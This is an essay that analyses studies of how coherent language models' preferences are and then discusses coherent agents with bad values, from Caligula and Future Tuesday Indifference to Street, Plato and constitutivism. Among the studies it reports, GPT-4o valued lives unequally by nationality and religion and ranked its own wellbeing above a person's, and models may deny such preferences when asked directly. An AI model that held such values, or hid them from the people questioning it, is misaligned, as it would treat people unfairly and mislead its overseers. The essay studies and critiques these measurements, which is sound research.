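In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models from 2024 and earlier on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, they gave the model two outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

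They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of picking x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the outcome with the higher mean 84 percent of the time. The outcome with the higher mean always has a more than 50 percent chance of being picked, so a model that fits the formula perfectly never has circular preferences.

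The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled sets of three outcomes and found that the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of the sets. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences in a quarter of the sets, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

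These results are not trivial in the way Shah's utility function for a twitching robot is. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so they could not explain an awkward choice by inventing a new outcome, and they checked the fitted utilities against choices they had not used for fitting.

The fit also passes the relabelling test. If two outcomes swap places in all of a model's choices, swapping their means and variances gives an equally good fit. If the model reverses every choice, changing the sign of every mean keeps the fit equally good, because Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). A model that preferred the asteroid to the kayak could therefore score as well as one that preferred the kayak.

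Completeness is harder to test this way. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and took this as a sign of completeness, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a gap in its preferences. To find one, a researcher would have to improve one of the outcomes slightly, such as by adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg, and see whether that settled the choice.

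### Whose lives count for more

Having found that the models' preferences were orderly, Mazeika and colleagues looked at what the models preferred and called some of the results "shocking". They asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, among other things, and fitted a curve for each good X:

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b

One can then calculate how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. Suppose a is 1 for lives in two countries and b is higher by 2.3 for the second. Saving one person in the second country then has the same utility as saving about ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, this method found that one Japanese life had roughly the same utility as ten American lives, and one atheist life roughly the same as ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing also had a higher utility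 than that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model's answers may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

These findings seem to show high coherence together with bad values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the exchange rates from the fitted utilities, but they relied on their own moral views to condemn the rates. A reader who thought the rates were fair would have calculated the same numbers. Not all the findings were alarming, since larger models were generally more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

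It is less certain that the rates measure how much GPT-4o values a life. The question was about the state of the world that each description implied, so a model might take news of lives saved in a poor country as a sign that the country's hospitals had improved, and prefer that news without valuing the people there more. The choice depends on both beliefs and desires, as it did for the woman who put arsenic in the tea.

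Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The share of open-ended questions to which it gave its highest-utility answer fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. The retraining therefore changed many of the model's preferences while only slightly weakening the link between them and its answers.

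### Models that keep picking the same letter

When the models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference, and counted a model that picked "A" in both orders of the outcomes as choosing each outcome half the time. Averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

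In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treated the same habit as violating an axiom. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and scored six conditions from 0 to 1.

| Condition | What the researchers checked | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 |
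| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely to be picked | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Rankings from separate pairs do not form a circle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio does not change the odds between the first two | 0.122–0.920 |

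GPT-4o scored 0.009 for reflexivity, meaning it picked the same label more than 99 percent of the time when the two portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that an investor would lose nothing by this. An indifferent person who had to answer might also always say "A". Whether the behaviour is a fault or a harmless habit therefore depends on how it is interpreted. Mazeika and colleagues' better predictions show that the habit can be separated from the models' preferences between outcomes, but not that the models use it to express indifference.

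The effect of a third portfolio is harder to excuse. Adding one should not change the odds between the first two, and GPT-4o scored 0.301 on this condition. In a single comparison, that score would mean the odds had changed more than fivefold. The model may still rank the two portfolios in the same order, so Buchanan and Foster conclude that its ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. The condition on odds differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

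Buchanan and Foster note that rationality alone does not require monotonicity, because someone who enjoys risk may prefer the riskier portfolio. Perfect monotonicity seems like the strongest evidence of rationality in the table, but all 12 models were averse to risk, so the condition matched their preferences. Monotonicity fails the relabelling test, which transitivity passes.

A model's answer to a forced choice may also depend on how the question is worded. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices by arguing that companies train models to avoid value judgments, so an open question may get only a hedged answer. It also cites evidence that reversing the order of the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) criticises most evaluations for using a single phrasing, and reports important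 inconsistencies in models' moral preferences across several phrasings.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this by varying the language, punctuation, wording and option labels, and by placing questions after long passages of code. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. However, they reported these checks mainly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and two sets of utilities can correlate strongly even if many close comparisons give different results.

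Language models look less coherent when they are asked for numbers instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied software that asks a language model how much a person would pay for something. In examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, they found that for six models no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This does not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the answers were about someone else's preferences. A model could also rank options consistently and still be bad at pricing them. Like the Thurstonian fit, Ford and colleagues' test does not depend on which options the answers favour.

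### Seven-step ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes showed much. They reasoned that if a model prefers one outcome to another, it should generally still prefer the first outcome after that outcome is improved. To test this, they turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into seven versions each, ordered from worst to best. For a recession, the first version would be the deepest, the fourth the original description and the seventh the mildest.

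The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with the same 30 other outcomes. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model picked the ladder outcome. This gave 3,000 curves of seven points for each model. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, both with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering). It also shows the number of ladders on which a model's direct choices between steps completely matched the researchers' order.

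| Model | Curves that passed, no reasoning | Curves that passed, reasoning | Ladders with full agreement, no reasoning | Ladders with full agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 56 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 70 | 85 |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than Mini in both conditions. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest of any model, at 80.1 percent. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues suggested, and that coherence does not simply increase with capability.

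This test requires a ranking of outcomes in advance. The researchers had Opus 4.6 write the ladders, with the instruction that a rational agent should always prefer a higher step to a lower one. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 then judged the ladders, and its checks, which included recovering the intended order, reduced their number from 146 to 100. The researchers had already left out some outcomes, such as a rise in the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews in the world, because they saw no direction in which these got better, though a missionary might see one. Of the ladders they kept, 29 were about American politics and policies.

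The checks show that the reviewers and the two models largely agreed about which steps were better, but not that an agent with a different order would be incoherent. A malevolent model that ranked every ladder backwards would produce falling curves and fail, even if its preferences were perfectly orderly. Ajayi and colleagues also report how well each curve fits the best rising or falling line. A completely reversed ranking could still score well on this measure, and the average fit was 0.932 out of 1.

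The unusual result for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shows why both measures are useful. Only 10.1 percent of its curves passed, but its average fit was 0.964. Most of the curves probably rose but had small dips, since another test by Ajayi and colleagues found a significant upward trend in 87.4 percent of them. Ajayi and colleagues describe the result as a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with that test.

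The researchers could use the tested model's ranking of the steps instead of their own. They would ask the model to compare the steps directly, order them by its answers, and check whether its other choices follow that order. This version would pass the relabelling test. Ajayi and colleagues already argue that the failures are internal contradictions, because most models' answers matched the intended order in well over 90 percent of direct comparisons.

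Their figures support this for the full-sized GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, it failed on 1,761 of its 3,000 curves. The 30 ladders on which it disagreed with some part of the order account for only 900 curves, so at least 861 failures must come from the 70 ladders whose order it fully accepted. That is at least 41 percent of the curves for those 70 ladders. The same calculation can't establish this for Nano without reasoning, because the 76 ladders on which it disagreed could account for all its failures.

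Even these failures do not prove that the model's preferences are circular. A curve fails if the model picks the fourth step in all 20 trials and the fifth in 19, though it clearly prefers both to the comparison outcome. The Thurstonian formula can also produce a dip like this. Suppose the comparison outcome always has utility 0, the fourth step has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and the fifth has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1. Under the formula, the model picks the fourth step 98 percent of the time and the fifth only 88 percent, although the fifth has the higher mean. Such a model would fit Mazeika and colleagues' utility function perfectly and still fail the ladder test.

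A flat curve, however, passes automatically. If a model prefers the comparison outcome to every step, its score stays at zero, so it never falls. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, which may partly explain its high score. Comparisons between models are therefore less informative than the percentages make them seem. The same is true of some comparisons between topics. Ajayi and colleagues found low scores for religion and suggested that models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learn from, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion.

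### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model may also give different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They ran each model many times on the same task and divided its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

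error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Hägele and colleagues use the Brier score as one of their measures of error. For a multiple-choice question, it represents an answer as a list of probabilities and takes the squared distance between that list and the correct one.

| Model's answers | Correct answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
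| A half the time, B half the time | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, B half the time | C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model behaves identically in the last two rows, so its variance is the same, but error-incoherence halves because the correct answer has changed. An observer can therefore measure variance without a target, but not error-incoherence. The target is the correct answer for science questions and code that passes every test for programming tasks, and neither requires a moral theory. Hägele and colleagues also asked questions about topics such as self-preservation, where the target depends on how people want an AI to behave. They had no clear target for open-ended versions of these questions, so they converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and reported only the variance.

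Models made less consistent errors on questions that they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models, which fits better with what Ajayi and colleagues found when they turned reasoning on. Reasoning itself therefore does not seem to make models erratic, and a long attempt may be one in which the model is already going wrong.

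Scale had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected, but a system acting in the world often can't do this because it can't go back and try again.

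Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But higher error-incoherence does not necessarily mean more erratic behaviour. If bias² falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.3 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the model has become more consistent and more accurate.

Variance also differs from incoherence between preferences. The job candidate who trades around the same circle of contracts every time has incoherent preferences, but her choices have no variance. If a poisoner uses a different poison for each victim, the variance is high when the observer records the poison and zero when the observer records whether the victim died.

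### Preferences that do not act as incentives

People usually work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

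The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition, and a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. Each model produced one entry for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was for.

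| Comparison | First entry judged better | Model–task combinations with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Instruction to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it, but offering the models an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Even an offer to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

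The preferences could still be real. A model might not believe in the sponsor, or might not expect extra effort to affect who wins. But models did worse work when a win would fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the stakes. Training may explain that result, since Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that models had probably learned not to help.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that disturbing preferences found by forced choice are not necessarily a safety concern. This seems right about effort, but a model's ranking of outcomes could matter directly if someone asked it to choose between them, for example when deciding which patients to treat first. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

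An observer who follows Lewis would attribute a desire to a model only if it helped to explain what the model does. According to Zhou and Ackerman's evidence, the fitted utilities explain the models' answers to one kind of question very well but don't explain the quality of their writing at all. The models may choose coherently even if nothing in them works the way a desire does in a person.

### What each measure assumes about value

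The next table lists what researchers must supply for each measure and whether swapping outcomes or answers in the model's choices can change the result.

| Measure | What the researchers supply | Result after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues' utility fit and count of circular preferences | A list of outcomes and a rule for averaging over orders | Same |
| Buchanan and Foster's transitivity | A list of portfolios | Same |
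| Buchanan and Foster's monotonicity | The view that more return and less risk is better | Can change |
| Ajayi and colleagues' ladder scores | A ranking of the steps on each ladder | Can change |
| Hägele and colleagues' variance | A decision about which differences between answers count | Same |
| Hägele and colleagues' error-incoherence | A target | Can change |
| Zhou and Ackerman's incentive test | A standard of good writing | Same |

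Zhou and Ackerman's judges needed a view about what makes an essay good, but not about which outcomes are worth funding, because the researchers took each ranking of outcomes from the model itself. Ajayi and colleagues could also take the order of their ladders from the model being tested, but they would then need a separate order for each model.

An observer cannot fix error-incoherence by taking the model's own average answer as the target. Bias is then zero by definition, so all the error is variance, and every model that ever changes its answer gets the maximum score of 1.

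## Coherent agents with terrible or strange values

GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives seemed to combine high coherence with bad values, but it was unclear whether the model valued anything. Philosophers can avoid that uncertainty by inventing an agent and stipulating what he wants. They start with an agent with bad values, correct all his false beliefs, remove every conflict among his attitudes, and ask whether the bad values remain.

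An agent's terrible values would sometimes disappear if the agent knew more. A father who beats his son because he thinks beatings build character may stop when he learns that they don't. But if he would keep beating him even after learning this, and his attitudes are consistent, neither ignorance nor inconsistency explains his cruelty.

### Gibbard's Caligula

The best-known agent of this kind is the philosopher Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who is named after the cruel Roman emperor and wants other people to suffer as much as possible. We can suppose that he knows what pain is like, does not think his victims deserve it, and wants nothing that conflicts with his aim. Steve Petersen reports in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that Gibbard used the example in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999) against Christine Korsgaard, who argues that consistent agency leads to morality.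 If such an agent is possible, consistency alone does not make anyone moral.

Some kinds of moral rationalism are compatible with the example. A rationalist can say that the suffering of Caligula's victims is a decisive reason to leave them alone, and that he is substantively irrational because he ignores it. But she can't call him structurally irrational unless she finds attitudes of his that conflict with each other.

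Gibbard had used a similar example in his book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) to ask what "rational" means. He imagined a woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than be plump enough to live, and whose preferences are perfectly coherent. Someone can accept that she is coherent and still think, without contradicting himself, that it makes no sense for her to starve. So "rational" can't just mean "coherent".

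Coherent villains are also a problem for theories that derive an agent's reasons from her own values. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (Mitchell 2023) defends one such theory, Humean constructivism, which originated with Sharon Street. On this theory, an agent's moral reasons depend on the relevant facts and on what she takes to be good or bad. Mitchell considers the objection that an ideally coherent, informed and imaginative killer with perverse values would then have moral reasons to murder, and thinks constructivists can answer it. The objection assumes both that such a killer is possible and that he has no reason to kill, and the second assumption is a judgment about value.

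### A man who does not care about future Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that a preference can be irrational without resting on any mistake. His example is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that the calendar is only a convention. Philosophers call his attitude Future Tuesday Indifference.

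On any Monday, a simple utility function can represent his preferences. It equals minus the total pain he expects on all days except future Tuesdays. If the operation would cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 5 on Wednesday, the utilities are 0 and −5, so he chooses Tuesday. As long as he ranks gambles by the average of these numbers, he satisfies all four axioms.

Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. Our reasons to want something usually come from features that make it worth wanting, and happening on a Tuesday is not such a feature. The man therefore prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. Someone who chose the worse pain as a penance, or to toughen himself up, might not be irrational. Parfit also tolerates whims. He thinks Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon is an excellent whim, since a person might simply like the idea.

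Parfit answers the complaint that nobody is like this by saying that many people care less about pain the further off it is. He imagines a man with a cruder version of that attitude, who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after it. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another character gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home and nothing to those who live a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit objects that all these people draw an arbitrary line.

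Caligula's cruelty has no such limits, since he wants other people to suffer on every day of the week and at any distance. Parfit says that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. He also says that it is irrational to want something that is worth avoiding. That criterion might cover Caligula, but applying it requires knowing what is worth avoiding, so it fails the relabelling test. Parfit's criticism of the man with Future Tuesday Indifference also fails the test, although it requires only the modest view that it doesn't matter which day of the week a pain falls on.

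Parfit was arguing against the theory that we have most reason to do what we would want if we knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. A defender may reply that nobody thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit answers that if this is true by definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, we can't easily tell whether it is true, and even a true prediction would not explain what is wrong with the desire. Anyone who says that Caligula would lose his taste for suffering if he thought clearly faces the same problem.

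### Hortense's plot against herself

Street defended Future Tuesday Indifference in 2009 by asking what life would be like for someone who had it. In her example, as Petersen describes it, a woman called Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. If she is good at choosing means to her ends, she has to prevent this. She might hire thugs to carry her to the hospital by force, and the plan must be a good one, because on Tuesday she will remember every detail of it. She could avoid this by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave like anyone else.

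Street describes Hortense as a person at war with herself, and is tempted to say there are two agents in one body. She also doubts that Hortense can fit Parfit's description exactly. Parfit's man agrees that he will be just as much himself on Tuesday, but Hortense treats her Tuesday self as an enemy.

Hortense's preferences about when to have her operation are consistent on each day, but they change between Monday and Tuesday. It is not obvious that this makes her incoherent. If she pays on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday, and pays on Tuesday to move it back, she loses money only because she has changed her mind. Unlike most people who change their minds, she knows in advance that she will. To call her incoherent, an observer needs a further requirement on how an agent's attitudes now should fit the attitudes she expects to have later.

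*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2019) examines a principle of this kind that David Sobel proposed in 2011. Sobel holds that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. Hortense will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the pain, so she has a reason on Monday not to arrange it. The principle does not mention pain or Tuesdays, and it passes the relabelling test. But it gives no grounds for criticizing Caligula, who will want people to suffer tomorrow as much as he does today and therefore has a reason to start preparing.

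Shemmer thinks Sobel's principle is too strong. Suppose a man learns that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. He doesn't think this would be wrong, but he sees nothing attractive in it now. By Sobel's principle, he already has a reason to start building his future fortune. Sobel defends the principle on the grounds that the present and future man are the same person. Shemmer replies that a man's birthday ten years from now is also his own, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. If Shemmer is right, we need another explanation of what, if anything, Hortense does wrong on Monday.

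### Pain that doesn't bother the person who feels it

Street also redesigned the example to remove the conflict. She imagined a creature who, because of a bizarre evolutionary history, undergoes a psychological change every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but he is as indifferent to it as the Buddha. He can book his operation for a Tuesday and go through with it calmly. Petersen agrees that this creature is coherent, and explains that he no longer seems absurd because he is avoiding the distress that pain normally causes, which he doesn't feel on Tuesdays.

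Street concluded that once we describe eccentrics fully, they turn out to be either incoherent, like Hortense, or less absurd than they seemed, like the calm creature.

Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, thinks neither of them is the man Parfit had in mind. He calls the calm creature Indy and points out that if Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. Indy is responding to how pain feels on that day, not to the date itself. Chappell instead proposes a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences are about Tuesdays as such. If this man wrongly believes that a Tuesday is a Wednesday, pain that day is as agonising for him as on any other.

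Chappell suggests a choice that would distinguish the two. A machine can give the person either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will make sure that he can't detach himself from the suffering, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. A man who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

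Chappell's man seems to be a counterexample to Street's conclusion. He has the same preferences all week, so he doesn't need to plot against himself, and describing him in more detail doesn't make his choice look more sensible. Street could still deny that he is irrational, as Hume would have, but she would have to admit that a coherent agent can be just as strange as he first appeared.

### Describing Caligula more fully

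According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's views, she similarly argues that Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, which is unlikely to be true of any actual human. She also argues that his reasons for valuing torture would probably seem less counterintuitive if we could imagine him in full and vivid detail.

The point about harmony shows at most that coherent Caligulas are rare. The point about detail worked for Indy because the details showed that there was less suffering on Tuesdays than we had thought. More detail can't do the same for Caligula, because the one thing he wants is for his victims to suffer. If a fuller description revealed that they weren't suffering, he would have failed to get what he wants, and we would have to imagine the case again with victims who were. More detail might make him easier to understand, for example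 if he belonged to a species that enjoys screams as people enjoy music, but his victims would suffer just as much.

Street mainly defends the view that Caligula could have a reason to torture people, which is compatible with everyone else having reasons to stop him. Whether or not she is right about reasons, a person can accept her view and still think that Caligula is both coherent and terrible.

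Street also uses coherent eccentrics to argue against people who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. *Moral Lottery* (2011), a post on Chappell's blog, quotes her argument that if there are such truths, we are probably "hopeless at recognizing" them, just like the coherent Caligula or an equally coherent man devoted to counting blades of grass. Chappell replies that this treats moral systems like tickets in a fair lottery, and asks why we should think each is equally likely to be true. This seems a good reply, but anyone who gives it has to rely on their own view of which moral systems are plausible and can't appeal to their coherence, since Caligula is coherent too.

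### Whether arbitrariness is a kind of incoherence

Perhaps Parfit's man is incoherent because he treats similar pains differently. Suppose anyone who wants to avoid pain on six days of the week must also want to avoid it on the seventh, unless the seventh differs in a way that isn't arbitrary. This rule looks procedural, since it only requires the man to extend desires he already has consistently. But it also looks like a substantive rule about what to care about, because somebody has to decide which differences are arbitrary.

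In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason* (2009), Michael Smith came to doubt that procedural principles of rationality can be separated from substantive ones. Petersen quotes his conclusion, drawn partly from Parfit's example, that there is no "clear distinction" between theories that accept only the first kind and theories that add the second.

The rule about the seventh day has two readings, which differ in what makes a difference arbitrary. On the first, a difference is arbitrary whenever the agent does not care about it for its own sake. The rule then passes the relabelling test, but Parfit's man satisfies it, because he does care which day it is. On the second, a difference is arbitrary whenever it is not worth caring about. Parfit's man then breaks the rule, but the rule fails the test. Smith's doubt therefore seems justified about the wording of such principles,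 but less so about what an observer needs to know to apply them.

In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith later found some merit in Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason to want something is evidence that it is desirable, just as a reason to believe something is evidence that it is true. If she is right, anyone who says the man has a reason to care about his Tuesdays is relying on a view about what is desirable. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives up his earlier account of how we can use reasoning to criticise a person's intrinsic desires, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

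A ban on arbitrary distinctions would be harder to apply to Caligula. The only distinction he draws is between himself and everyone else, and people draw the same one when they care more about their own toothache than about a stranger's.

### From a description to a possibility

Being able to describe something does not show that it is possible. A novelist could write about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, and readers might not notice anything wrong, although Euclid proved there isn't one. Parfit's one-paragraph description of Future Tuesday Indifference gave no hint that someone with this attitude might need to hire thugs. The description of Caligula may also hide a conflict.

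His preferences satisfy the axioms, since they are a coherent benevolent agent's preferences in reverse. But this does not show that a mind could have these preferences along with all the beliefs, feelings and habits it needs.

Someone who thinks a coherent Caligula is impossible has to say what else in him would conflict. She might argue that nobody can fully understand suffering without being moved to relieve it, so a well-informed Caligula would feel pity, which would conflict with his aim. This may be true of most people, but a skilled torturer seems to understand suffering well enough to know how to cause it. If she replies that he doesn't really understand it because he feels no pity, she has made pity part of her definition of understanding, and Parfit's objection to definitions of clear thinking applies to her too.

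### Vice as inner disorder

Plato would have expected to find a conflict in Caligula. In the *Republic*, Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, who thinks people gain by being unjust. Socrates points out that a gang of thieves can't achieve anything if its members keep wronging one another. He claims that injustice has the same effect within a person, setting him against himself and making him unable to act. Later he describes the tyrant, whose lawless desires have taken over his soul. He says the tyrant is the least able of anyone to do what he really wants, even though he seems able to do whatever he likes, and that he lives in fear and regret.

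The example of the thieves does not prove as much as Socrates needs. Thieves who share the loot fairly can go on robbing everyone else. They need order within the gang, and by analogy a person needs order among his own desires, which Caligula has. Plato's tyrant lacks it because his desires are many and unruly. Plato also describes a man who lives for money and holds down his other appetites by force. Plato thinks this man is divided too, because he still has those appetites.

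Aristotle's remarks on the subject are hard to reconcile. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that bad people are at odds with themselves, full of regret, and eager for company because they can't stand to be alone with their memories. But in Book VII he says that the self-indulgent man has no regrets, because he stands by his choice, whereas the weak-willed man regrets what he has done. The self-indulgent man resembles a much milder Caligula in that his desires agree with his judgment and both are wrong.

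These claims may often be true of human beings. People want affection, trust and safety, and they tend to lose all three when they are cruel. Officers of the historical Caligula's guard murdered him less than four years into his reign. But a plan can fail without being incoherent, and a man who cared nothing for his own safety could accept the risk of assassination.

If vice is disorder in every possible agent, then even a bad agent without human needs must have some internal conflict. Plato's examples don't establish this, because the thieves and the tyrant each have many desires that can conflict. A creature that wanted only for others to suffer would have no other desire to conflict with that one.

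### Good people with muddled attitudes

If a coherent Caligula is possible, coherence is not sufficient for goodness. But this possibility does not show how common such agents are, and most people might still become kinder if they became more coherent.

Whether coherence is necessary for goodness is a separate question. Suppose a woman looks after a sick neighbour, lends money to anyone in trouble, and can't bear to see people left out. She has also promised to be in two places at the same time on Saturday. Asked about charities, she prefers the hospice to the school, the school to the animal shelter, and the animal shelter to the hospice. She might do more good if she kept a diary to avoid conflicting promises, and Gustafsson's dean could probably take some of her money. But her aims are worth pursuing, and few people would think less of her character for ranking charities in a circle.

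Becoming more coherent can even make a good person act worse. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to return him to his owner. He writes a letter telling her where Jim is, then tears it up, although he expects to go to hell for it. Huck is akratic, meaning that he acts against his own judgment. He could have made his attitudes coherent by sending the letter or, far better, by giving up his belief about what he owed Jim's owner.

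In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate. We can imagine someone whose two closest friends have applied for the same job. She wants each of them to get it, and she might be a worse friend if she talked herself out of one of these desires.

However, a good person can't be completely incoherent. If the woman with the sick neighbour forgot each plan as soon as she made it, and wanted him to recover one minute and to die the next, nobody could say she was trying to help him. She can have good aims only if she is coherent enough to have aims at all, though making two appointments for Saturday doesn't prevent that.

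## Arguments that consistent agency leads to morality

Some philosophers have argued that anyone coherent enough to have aims is committed to morality. On their view, an agent can satisfy the axioms of preference and still be inconsistent. A Caligula whose preferences satisfied the axioms would find that he was contradicting himself if he thought hard enough about what he was doing.

Most of these arguments belong to constitutivism, the view that norms, perhaps including moral ones, follow from what it is to be an agent. Constitutivists usually compare acting to playing chess. Someone who keeps moving her rooks diagonally is not playing chess, so anyone who does play has to follow the rule about rooks, and we need no theory of value to explain why. Constitutivists think acting has rules of this kind too. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that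 they have to show both that moral norms follow from the nature of agency and that people can't avoid being agents in the way they can avoid playing chess.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Christine Korsgaard's argument, which she developed from Kant's, begins with a difference between people and other animals. A hungry dog just eats, but a person who wants something can notice that she wants it and ask whether that is a reason to act. Suppose the poisoner wants her uncle's money. Once she stops to think, her desire alone no longer settles what she will do. She has to decide whether it is a reason to kill him, and if she kills him, she has accepted some principle that makes it one.

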